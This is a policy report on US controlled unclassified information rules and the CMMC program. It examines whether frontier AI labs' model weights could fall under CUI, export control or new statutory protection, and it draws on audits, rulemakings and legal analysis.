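# Controlled unclassified information rules and CMMC as a model for securing AI labs

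## What is the middle tier of information security, and why consider it for AI labs?

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the United States government's term for information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Much of it is stored on private companies' computers. For example, the engineering drawings that a machine shop uses to make aircraft parts may be CUI, even if nobody in the shop holds a security clearance. Since 2010 the government has created a common category for such data, a technical standard for protecting it and contract clauses that bind the companies. In the defense sector it added the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking that companies follow these rules.

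The rules for controlled unclassified information form the middle of three tiers. The tier below covers routine contract information, which requires a short list of basic precautions, and the tier above covers classified information, which requires government clearances. The middle tier is relevant to AI because the few frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, now hold files that a hostile government would have good reason to steal. Those files are more sensitive than ordinary business records but are not state secrets.

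The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, runs CMMC. Official texts use both names, and "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either one.

### The three tiers

The lowest tier protects federal contract information (FCI), which is non-public information that the government supplies, or that a firm generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. FCI excludes the simple data needed to process payments. The tier dates from a final rule, DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Basic Safeguarding of Contractor Information Systems* (2016), which added a standard clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules.

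The current clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021), lists 15 controls. These include limiting access to authorized users, verifying their identities, wiping or destroying storage media before disposal, escorting visitors, correcting flaws "in a timely manner" and keeping anti-malware tools up to date. The clause doesn't define "timely" in days or set a minimum strength for the identity check. A competently run business would do most of this anyway. Contractors must also include these terms in their contracts with subcontractors that may hold FCI, except those that sell off-the-shelf commercial products.

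The middle tier requires much more. A defense contractor that holds CUI must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting government data on systems the government does not run. A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's set of contract terms, imposes this obligation and also covers the reporting of cyber incidents. According to the Department of War, the current CMMC rules require such a contractor to assess itself every three years and affirm its compliance every year. It may temporarily leave some requirements unmet if it lists them in a plan of action and meets them within 180 days. A firm that holds only FCI must assess itself every year and may not use such a plan.

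Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a government security agency must find a company eligible before the company or its employees may have access to classified information. A government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself, and the need for access must arise from a legitimate government requirement. The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program must all hold clearances. The agency can refuse a company if it judges that foreign owners have too much influence over it.

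The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises cleared contractors. Its *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* explains that the agency must also assess and authorize a contractor's computer systems before they process classified data. DCSA does this work for the Pentagon and 35 other federal agencies, according to its *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*. For fiscal year 2024, DCSA (2025) counted about 13,000 cleared contractor facilities, 4,670 security reviews and 5,200 accredited computer systems, or roughly one review for every three facilities.

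The tiers differ in how many requirements they impose, who must be satisfied that a firm meets them, and when. A firm with FCI certifies its own compliance, while a firm that handles classified material must satisfy the government before receiving any. The Pentagon designed CMMC to move the middle tier partway from self-certification toward prior approval by having outside assessors examine many contractors before they could win a contract, but that part of the program has now stopped.

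The FAR itself has a gap where the middle tier would go. In Part 40 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a recent rewrite of the regulation, the subpart on safeguarding information has one section on classified information and another on basic safeguarding, and none on CUI. Defense contractors meet the CUI rules through the Pentagon's separate clauses. (The rewrite also gave the basic clause a new number, 52.240-93 in place of 52.204-21, according to Summit 7's *Why the RFO ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, a compliance vendor's guide. The Pentagon's own CMMC page still uses the old one.)

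### Who does what

No single agency runs the middle tier. The National Archives decides what counts as CUI. According to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, an executive order put the Archives in charge of the program across the executive branch, and the Archivist delegated the work to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO directs agencies, and in a notice of 2 September 2026, ISOO (2026) told them to give every prime contractor that needs access to CUI specific guidance on which government-supplied information is CUI, how to identify CUI that the contractor develops itself, and how to challenge a designation. The notice states that it does not bind the public unless law or regulation authorizes that or a contract incorporates it. The Archives therefore cannot bind a company just by defining a category of protected information.

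The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical requirements but, as a standards body, does not enforce them. The Pentagon makes them binding by writing them into contracts, and prime contractors pass them on to their suppliers.

In the simplest case, a contractor assesses its own compliance and enters the result in a Pentagon database. For more sensitive work, the CMMC rules provide for an assessment by a private firm, called a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO). At the highest CMMC level, a Pentagon team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), assesses the contractor. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will not require new C3PAO or DIBCAC certifications during the suspension, which leaves self-assessment and any government-led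 assessments that officials choose to carry out.

When a contractor's claims about its security turn out to be false, the Justice Department can use the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government money and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes two recent cases in *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). In November 2026 the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million, the largest public settlement of this kind, and Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million. Both cases came to light through insiders who became whistleblowers, rather than through assessors. The whistleblower at ILC was its former director of cybersecurity. These are settlements of allegations, so no court has ruled on the facts.

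### Model weights as a target

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. A 2024 report by the research organization RAND on how to protect weights defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

Developers spend heavily on data, algorithms and computing power to produce a model's weights, which is why RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A thief avoids that expense by copying the file, but also needs some knowledge of the model's design and hardware able to run it. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

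Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. When customers use a model through the lab's own service, the lab can filter and log their requests and close their accounts. Someone with a stolen copy avoids these checks and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The lab cannot recall the copy, and because copying leaves the original in place, the lab may not notice the theft.

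*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm Irregular, summarizes the findings of the RAND report, which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a lab and sorts attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources. It then estimates how feasible each attack is for each kind of attacker, and defines five security levels. This sorting matters for any proposal to borrow a security standard, because a control that stops a criminal gang may do very little against an intelligence service.

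The national-security argument depends partly on models that did not exist when RAND did its work. Sella Nevo, another co-author, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he was most concerned about future models. He thought it plausible that within two years models would have significant national security importance, for instance because malicious actors could use them to develop biological weapons. If models do not become that important, weight theft mostly hurts the lab's business, and the case for government rules is much weaker.

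### Between commercial security and classification

Labs already have a strong motive to guard their weights, which are their main asset. But a company has reason to spend on security only until another dollar saves it less than a dollar of its own expected losses. If a foreign military or a terrorist group obtains the model, much of the harm falls on people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and the company doesn't count that harm when deciding how much to spend. Ordinary commercial practice also gives outsiders no way to verify what a lab has done. RAND judged that if AI capabilities rose quickly, investment would have to start at once for security to be sufficient. It also judged that existing security frameworks lay strong foundations, but that developers and policymakers lacked a shared language for threats and security outcomes.

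Classification would be strict enough, but it fits a commercial lab badly and may not be legally available. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the governing order, officials may classify information only if the federal government owns, produces or controls it, and if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Weights that a company trains with its own money, on computers it owns or rents, to sell to the public do not obviously meet the first condition. A government contract to build a model might change that.

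The practical obstacles are as serious. A lab would need a sponsor and a government requirement for access, and foreign investors could count against it. Every employee who handled the weights would need a clearance, which is awkward for companies that recruit researchers worldwide. A commercial model's weights are also stored on the many servers that answer customers' queries, and each of those systems would need government authorization first. A lab could probably meet these requirements for a model it built for an intelligence agency, but it is hard to see how it could meet them for a commercial chatbot.

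The middle tier avoids most of these difficulties. A company under CUI rules can keep its staff without getting them security clearances, and it can continue to sell its product. It must accept a written list of requirements, and it faces legal penalties if it lies about meeting them. The standard, the contract clauses and a body of trained assessors already exist, so policymakers would not have to create them.

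There are also reasons to doubt that this tier is enough for AI labs. The 110 requirements are a general baseline for protecting sensitive data at many kinds of suppliers, and they were not written with a file of a trillion model weights in mind. NIST has a separate supplement, SP 800-172, for data that skilled state-backed attackers are likely to pursue, and those attackers are at the top of RAND's range. A lab could meet all 110 requirements and still lose its weights to one of them.

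### From the 2010 order to the 2026 suspension

The program began on 4 November 2010, when President Obama signed *Executive Order 13556*. The order was meant to replace what it calls an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of markings and policies that each agency had made up for itself. The regulation that carries out the order came almost six years later, on 14 September 2016, according to the National Archives' *CUI Policy and Guidance*.

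The Pentagon introduced CMMC in 2020 and revised it in 2021, cutting its levels from five to three and allowing more self-assessment (MeriTalk, *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026). It finalized the program rule in October 2024 (National Law Review, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, 2026). The rollout started on 10 November 2025 with a phase of mostly self-assessments, which was expected to last until 9 November 2026 (Department of War, *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!*, 2025). Third-party certification would have begun the next day, with the top level following in 2027 and full implementation in 2028.

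On 13 July 2026, four months before certification was due to start, the Pentagon suspended everything after the self-assessment phase, citing the burden on contractors. Contractors still had to protect the data. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Much of the guidance from before July still describes the old schedule as current.

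Whether these rules could be used for frontier labs depends on two questions. The first is whether model weights could fall under them, since CUI is information that the government holds or that someone holds on its behalf, and a lab makes its weights for itself. The second is whether companies that sign the clauses actually protect the data, and whether anyone finds out when they don't.

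## What counts as controlled unclassified information, and who decides?

An agency can designate information as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to restrict that kind of information and the National Archives has approved the category. Both requirements come from Executive Order 13556 and the 2016 regulation that implements it, 32 CFR Part 2002. An agency therefore cannot designate information as CUI solely because it considers the information sensitive.

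### What the order replaced

President Obama's order replaced labels such as the Pentagon's "For Official Use Only" and the State Department's "Sensitive but Unclassified". *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info* (Aftergood, 2010) put the number of others at over a hundred. An official who received a document from another agency often could not tell from its label how to store it or who else could read it. Obama wrote in the order that the policies behind these labels were often "hidden from public view" (Federal Register, 2010).

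The order was therefore partly a measure against secrecy. It made the approved categories the "exclusive designations" for unclassified information that needs protection, so an agency may no longer restrict a document under its own label. The regulation also forbids officials to mark something CUI to hide negligence or prevent embarrassment. Marking information that doesn't qualify may also count as misuse.

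### The definition

Section 2002.4 of the National Archives regulation requires a connection to the government as well as a legal basis. The government must create or possess the information, or another entity must do so "for or on behalf of the Government".

The definition excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems if the information "did not come from, or was not created or possessed by or for," the executive branch or anyone acting on its behalf. The sensible reading is that this exclusion covers only information with no such connection to an agency. Taken literally, the first "or" would also exempt a drawing that a contractor made for the Pentagon, because the drawing did not come from the Pentagon. That would contradict the first half of the definition.

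On that reading, the same information can be CUI in one place and not in another. Suppose a company designs a pump with its own money and sends the design to an agency that is considering buying the pump. If a law lets the agency withhold companies' trade secrets, the agency's copy can be CUI, but the original the company keeps is not. This is the main difficulty in applying the rules to model weights.

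The legal-basis test is also fairly strict. A statute qualifies if it requires agencies to protect the information or "specifically permits" them to, for instance by providing that an agency "may" release it or that it "is exempt from" disclosure rules. An agency head's general power to make decisions or assess risks does not qualify, so a cabinet secretary who thinks a new technology is dangerous can't create a CUI category by memo. The agency first needs a suitable law, regulation or government-wide policy, which its senior CUI official submits to the Archives. The Archives then decides whether to approve a category.

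### The Registry, CUI Basic and CUI Specified

The Archives publishes the approved categories in an online CUI Registry. The Registry describes each category and lists its legal authority and the markings to use. Categories include medical, personnel, contracting and export-controlled information.

The regulation divides CUI into two kinds, depending on whether the underlying law sets out its own controls. If a statute only allows an agency to withhold a certain kind of inspection record, without setting out how to protect it, the record is CUI Basic and the regulation's standard controls apply. If the statute also named the officials who could read the record, it would be CUI Specified, and holders would have to follow the statute on who could read it and the standard controls on everything else. CUI Specified isn't necessarily more sensitive than CUI Basic, since its controls may be stricter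 than the standard ones or just different.

Agencies must use NIST SP 800-171 as the security standard for CUI Basic on a contractor's own computers. They may not require the contractor to run those computers as if they were government systems, or add handling rules that the CUI program doesn't allow. But they can agree with a contractor to protect the information above the regulation's default confidentiality level of "moderate."

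### One drawing from designation to decontrol

A Pentagon program office might want to send a machine shop an engineering drawing of a bracket for a military aircraft. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information Program* (2023), the Pentagon keeps its own version of the Registry, which gives engineering drawings as an example of Controlled Technical Information. That category covers data with a military or space application that people use to design, make, operate or maintain goods. The bracket drawing qualifies, so the office designates it as CUI.

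The office then puts "CUI" in the header and footer and adds a five-line block, called a designation indicator, to the first page. The block lists the Pentagon component and the office that made the decision, the CUI category, any limit on distribution, and a phone number or mailbox. For technical information, the limit is a lettered distribution statement. Statement A allows public release, Statement B limits the drawing to government agencies, and Statement D limits it to the Pentagon and its contractors. The office would probably choose D, because B would shut out the machine shop.

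The office must tell the shop at contract award which information is CUI. Before sending the drawing, the office must reasonably expect that the shop has a lawful government purpose for receiving it and a basic understanding of how to handle it. The shop may pass the drawing to a subcontractor that needs it for the same work, if the distribution statement allows. When a shop engineer copies the bracket's dimensions into a work instruction, the instruction also contains CUI.

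The controls end when the law no longer requires them, when the agency releases the drawing to the public, or at a date or event the agency set in advance. The shop can also ask the agency to lift them. A leak does not end them, so a drawing hackers posted online is still CUI. The end of controls does not give the shop permission to publish the drawing.

Under the 2016 regulation, agencies should set an end date or event "where feasible". In its notice of 2 September 2026, ISOO told agencies to include one with all CUI. The Pentagon's five-line block, as described in the 2023 audit, has no line for a date.

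### Who designates, and what to do about a missing mark

Under the Pentagon's rules, whoever holds a document when it is created decides whether it contains CUI, and that person may work for a contractor. If the machine shop redesigns the bracket under its contract, for example, an engineer there may have to mark the new drawing. But the regulation requires an executive branch agency to designate the information as CUI or approve its designation, and the document must name that agency. The engineer is applying the agency's judgment and needs its guidance to do so. The September 2026 notice lists twelve subjects that this guidance must cover, including marking, training, reporting misuse, and penalties.

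Holders must protect information that qualifies as CUI even if it isn't marked. The regulation binds private firms only through contracts and other agreements, which must require them to follow it. A contractor who suspects that a document lacks a mark, or has the wrong one, should notify the agency that sent it. While a challenge to a mark is pending, the contractor should keep protecting the document as marked. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, say when it expects to answer and name the official who will decide. It must also accept anonymous challenges and protect challengers from retaliation. The regulation sets no deadline for an answer. A contractor who disagrees with the answer can take the dispute to ISOO and, in principle, appeal as far as the President.

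The label "For Official Use Only" no longer has any force, but the Pentagon does not require its offices to re-mark old documents. A contractor holding a ten-year-old drawing with that stamp has to work out or ask whether its contents count as CUI. Wrongly treating the drawing as ordinary may breach the contract, while treating it as CUI adds some expense and inconvenience, so cautious contractors have a reason to protect more than the rules require.

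### How well the Pentagon marks its documents

For the 2023 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed 300 of the 5,527 documents that nine Pentagon organizations had identified as containing CUI. Of the 300, 139 (46 percent) had no CUI header and footer, and 145 (48 percent) had no designation indicator. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so these percentages don't give an error rate for the whole Pentagon.

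The failures were also uneven. An Army support command had marked none of its 44 documents correctly, and a Navy carrier strike group had left the header and footer off 32 of 36. Together with an Air Force intelligence wing, these units accounted for 109 of the 139 documents without headers and footers. The office that oversees operational testing had missed only one of 36. Officials at the three worst units partly blamed databases, forms and templates that still inserted "For Official Use Only". The menu in the Army's document registry had no CUI option. Much of the problem was therefore outdated software, which is easier to fix than poor judgment, though the Army estimated that one of its systems would not have a CUI option until May 2025.

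Three contractors did much better. Only three of their 103 documents lacked the header and footer, and one lacked the designation indicator. But the government had supplied 39 of the 103, so the result describes only 64 documents from two companies.

The audit's more important limit for contractors is that the auditors started with documents somebody had already recognized as CUI, so they could not measure how often officials failed to recognize CUI or marked ordinary documents as CUI. An Army security official objected that the Pentagon's instruction gave users very little help in identifying CUI, while classified information had a directive, an instruction and three manuals. The auditors replied that the existing guidance was sufficient to determine the required markings. That may be true for someone who already knows a document contains CUI, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about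 identifying it.

Pentagon components report a much lower rate of marking errors than auditors found. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), components reviewed over 48,000 of their documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024, and reported that 9 percent and 11 percent, respectively, lacked the designation indicator. The inspector general's staff compared this with more than 100 documents collected during their four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine. After grouping recurring documents, they had 40 types, of which 28 had no indicator or still used the old label.

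Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole department, because the components assessed themselves and the inspector general's set was small and came from one area of work. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that self-review misses many errors. In January 2026, seven of the eight recommendations the 2023 audit made to the responsible under secretary were still open.

Government-wide oversight relies partly on the same kind of evidence. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) draws on agencies' self-assessments and ISOO's targeted inspections. ISOO also reviewed nine of the guides that tell staff how to classify information, from the Commerce and State departments and a Pentagon research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Those reviews concerned classified information, but the Pentagon wants its own guides to identify CUI too, and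 Congress has required all of them to include CUI marking instructions by January 2029.

Marking errors also restrict information too much. In the 2026 review, all 12 document types that had an indicator also had a distribution limit, which for eight of them was federal employees only or federal employees and contractors. Read literally, those limits exclude Congress. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon make "None" the default.

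### The proposed government-wide clause

The government's general purchasing rules still lack a standard CUI clause. The government first proposed one on 15 January 2025, more than 14 years after the executive order, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025). That version included a common definition of CUI and a standard form, according to JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems*. Public comments closed in March 2025, and the government did not finalize it.

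On 23 June 2026 the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council published a revised proposal on CUI as part of its wider rewrite of federal purchasing rules. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that the proposal would give civilian agencies' contractors duties like those defense contractors already have. Comments were due on 23 July. Secureframe's *The FAR CUI Rule*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the proposal would adopt Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and require contractors to report incidents within 72 hours.

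How to treat unmarked information is disputed here too. The council asked how contractors should identify and report incidents that involve unmarked or mismarked CUI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment*. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the council in *FAR Overhaul CUI Provisions* to define objectively what counts as "clear evidence" that information is probably CUI despite a missing or wrong mark. Without a definition, a contractor would learn whether it had judged correctly only after something went wrong. Until the council issues a final rule, each civilian agency has to write its own CUI terms into its contracts.

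## Could model weights be controlled unclassified information?

Weights that a lab trains for its own business are almost certainly not CUI, because the lab neither makes nor holds them for the government. Weights can be CUI when an agency holds a copy or hires a company to build the model, as long as some law requires or permits the agency to restrict them. No court or agency appears to have ruled on the question, and published legal analysis is scarce, so the answers below are this report's own inferences from the text of the regulation.

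### Applying the definition

Model weights would have to meet two conditions in the National Archives regulation to count as CUI. The government, or someone acting "for or on behalf of" it, must create or possess the weights, and agencies must have a legal basis for controlling them. According to an article in The Government Contractor (2024), the easiest way to understand CUI is to learn what it excludes.

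The format of model weights does not prevent them from being controlled unclassified information. The regulation's definition of a document includes computer disks and electronic data compilations over which an agency has authority.

The phrase "on behalf of" is harder to apply. Under the regulation, a company acts on an agency's behalf when it runs a computer system, or maintains or collects information, in order to process, store or transmit federal information, and this work is more than incidental to supplying a product or service. A lab that sells an agency access to its chatbot stores the weights, but they aren't federal information, and storing them is incidental to the service. However, the definition of CUI also covers information that a company creates or possesses "for" the government. Several of the hard cases depend on the meaning of "for", which the regulation doesn't define.

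Legally, weights would probably have to fit an existing category of controlled unclassified information. The most likely candidates are companies' proprietary information, technical data with a military use, and export-controlled information.

### Five cases

If a lab trains a chatbot with its investors' money and sells access to the public, the weights are not CUI, however much harm their theft would do, because the lab made them for itself and they have no connection to the government. This remains true if an agency subscribes to the chatbot, because the agency receives the answers but not the weights. The conclusion is weakest for a lab that also does government work. If the lab trains its commercial model on data that an agency supplied, or carries over improvements it developed under a contract, some of what is in the weights came from the government. Training spreads the influence of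 each document across the file, so the lab can't remove that part as it could remove a page from a manual.

An agency might instead license the same model and run its own copy, perhaps on a network with no internet connection. Because the government would then possess the weights, the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authorization, is a plausible legal basis for protecting them. The agency's copy could therefore be CUI while the lab's original is not, as with a pump design that a company sends to a possible buyer. A thief could still try to steal the lab's copy, which the CUI rules would not cover.

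It is unclear whether a copy of the weights counts as controlled unclassified information when the lab runs it on servers reserved for the agency. The lab arguably possesses that copy "for" the government, but it could argue that the copy is its own property and part of an ordinary commercial service. The lab and the agency could avoid the dispute by writing security terms into the license.

The answer changes when a company fine-tunes an existing model on CUI, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller set of data. Suppose the Air Force hires a company to fine-tune a model on restricted maintenance manuals. The company is clearly making the new weights for the government, so the question is whether they contain the restricted information. Under the regulation, "re-use" means incorporating, restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document. If mechanics can get the model to repeat a torque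 setting from a manual, the weights incorporate that manual in any ordinary sense, but they probably don't if the model has only learned to write in the style of a manual.

The fine-tuned weights are therefore best treated as CUI. Precision Federal's *CUI Handling for Federal AI*, a vendor's guide without legal authority, also advises this for weights that "carry CUI content". It is hard to tell which weights do, because models memorize some of their training text and generalize from the rest, and inspecting a weight file doesn't show which text was memorized. Testers can show that a model repeats a passage, but they can't easily show that it never will. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small add-on file, so a company could restrict access to that file and keep using the original model for other customers. If the company instead adjusts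 all the weights, it has to protect the whole weight file.

Federally funded weights that a company produces for the government meet the government-connection test because of the purpose of the work, not the funding. A university that trains a model with a research grant and publishes the results is probably not working "for" the agency in the regulation's sense, although the terms of the grant could change that. A contractor that builds a target-recognition model for the Army is working for the Army in that sense. The model's weights have a direct military use, so they could qualify as Controlled Technical Information, the category that covers the bracket drawing for a military aircraft.

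The legal basis is the weak point in this case, especially for civilian models. If a tax agency pays for a model that answers taxpayers' questions, there may be no law that permits the agency to restrict the weights as such. The regulation would then class them as "uncontrolled unclassified information", which agencies protect only under the general federal law on information security. A new basis may be on the way for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires security rules for AI systems the Pentagon acquires and names their weights in the definition.

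Openly published weights are not CUI. An agency can download a copy, but it has no legal reason to protect a file that anyone can download. Protection would also be futile, since Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The exception is unauthorized publication, since a leak does not end CUI controls. If the Army's contractor posted the target-recognition weights online, it would still have to protect its own copy, even if foreign governments already had the file.

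### Export control as a route

Export control seems a more promising way to bring private weights under federal protection, because it covers information that companies develop for themselves. The government has tried it twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, created classification 4E091 for model weights. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that it covered the parameters of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule defined parameters as any values learned in training, and it counted operations used for later fine-tuning but not for collecting and curating the training data.

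A company needed a license to send such weights to any country. The control applied only to closed weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that the control also exempted weaker closed models and that companies could store the most advanced US weights abroad only under stringent security conditions. BIS also added a "red flag" warning cloud companies to be suspicious of certain foreign-headquartered customers who wanted to train a model large enough to fall under the control (BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*).

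Companies never had to comply with the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit agency, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had only begun to rescind it. It also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. A new BIS rule on remote access to chips formally repealed the original rule on 19 November 2026 by removing 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

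The second attempt was faster and much less orderly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, giving them access to abilities such as writing working attack code. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it ended the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*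 (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and to treat remote access as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software through the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests Commerce could answer that access might amount to handing the model over, because users can train their own model on its replies to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. But the essay also notes that potential access to technology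 does not by itself count as a release under the export regulations. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Weights are an easier case than access, because a lab that sends a weight file to a foreign company has clearly transferred something. But weights may not count as "technology" under the export regulations, which covers information required to develop, produce or use some other item. As of late November 2026, weights no longer have their own export classification. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could create one quickly by placing models of concern in a temporary holding category. Commerce could also send another letter. Models built for military use may fall under the State Department's separate controls on arms exports. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says it depends on the case whether a model is a "defense article" or its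 design and training data are controlled "technical data".

Even a clear export control on weights would not make a lab's own weights CUI. The control could provide the legal basis, because the CUI Registry has a category for export-controlled information, but not the government connection. A company that designs a precision machine tool with its own money may need a license to send the drawings abroad, but the drawings aren't CUI while they stay in its files.

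Export control restricts who may receive a file, while CUI rules prescribe how the holder must protect it. A company that never sends the file abroad or shows it to a foreign national may satisfy export control with ordinary computer security. The 2025 rule's conditions for storing weights abroad were an exception, but they didn't apply to weights stored in the United States. Export control also restricts staffing much more. Section 1's argument that a lab under CUI rules could keep its foreign researchers without clearances would fail if the weights were also export-controlled, because the lab would need a license or an exemption for many of those researchers.

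### Laws that reach private information directly

Congress has sometimes protected unclassified information that private companies create and keep. The clearest example is Safeguards Information, meaning details about how nuclear facilities protect their material and vital equipment. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prohibit the unauthorized disclosure of these details. The Commission's rules apply to anyone who produces, receives or acquires them, so a power company has to protect a security plan that its own employees wrote. To see the information, a person needs a reason to know it and, in most cases, a background check that includes their FBI criminal history. Violators can face civil penalties even if they don't hold a nuclear license. Congress also told the Commission to impose only the minimum restrictions needed.

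The Transportation Security Administration has similar rules for Sensitive Security Information, which bind airlines and airport operators, among others. The rules cover documents such as airline security programs and the vulnerability assessments that companies prepare for federal security programs. Holders must take reasonable steps to protect the documents, share them only with people who need them and refer outside requests to the government.

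Congress gave a similar program for chemical plants only temporary authority, and let it expire in July 2023. The program had required plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to assess their vulnerability to terrorism, write security plans, and protect the assessments and plans as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. An AI law with an expiry date could lapse just as labs finished building the security it required.

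These precedents show that Congress can make a company protect unclassified information without a contract, but the analogy with weights is incomplete. All three regimes protect information about security at businesses the government already regulated, and publishing an airport's security plan has little value to anyone except an attacker. Weights are a lab's product, which developers have commercial and scientific reasons to share, and an AI lab needs no federal license to operate. A law modeled on Safeguards Information would fit a lab's security plans and vulnerability reports quite well, but applying it to the weights would be a larger step.

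### What a new law would need

Even if the definition of CUI changed and the Registry listed model weights as a category, a lab that had signed no agreement would have no new duty to protect them, because the National Archives regulation binds private firms only through agreements. Agencies could put security terms for a lab's commercial weights in their contracts, but a lab could avoid them by not selling to the government.

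Congress would therefore have to impose the duty by statute. It would need to define the models covered, choose an enforcement agency and security standard, and set penalties. The definition is probably the hardest part. The 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect what a model can do, and a developer may later achieve the same abilities with less computation. A threshold based on abilities would track the danger more closely, but a lab wouldn't know whether the law applied until someone had tested the model.

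If the statute stopped developers from publishing weights, it would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. The usual precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to share a paper and source code for an encryption algorithm. A district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, as an article in Lawfare recounts. The court relied on the fact that people write and read source code. Nobody reads weights that way, which is the best argument that they are different. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems prudent, since courts could take years to settle the question. A law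 that only required labs to guard weights they had chosen to keep secret would face much less difficulty, because it would not stop anyone from publishing.

### The case for and against designation

Designating model weights as CUI seems to have few named advocates, and most of the arguments for it come from related debates. The main argument is that the standard already exists. Congress accepted a version of this argument when it told the Pentagon to build its AI security rules on NIST publications and CMMC as far as feasible. Companies and assessors also know the vocabulary, including the system security plan, the plan of action and the lettered distribution statement, which would supply some of the shared language that RAND found missing. And a legal duty would let the government penalize a lab that broke its security promises.

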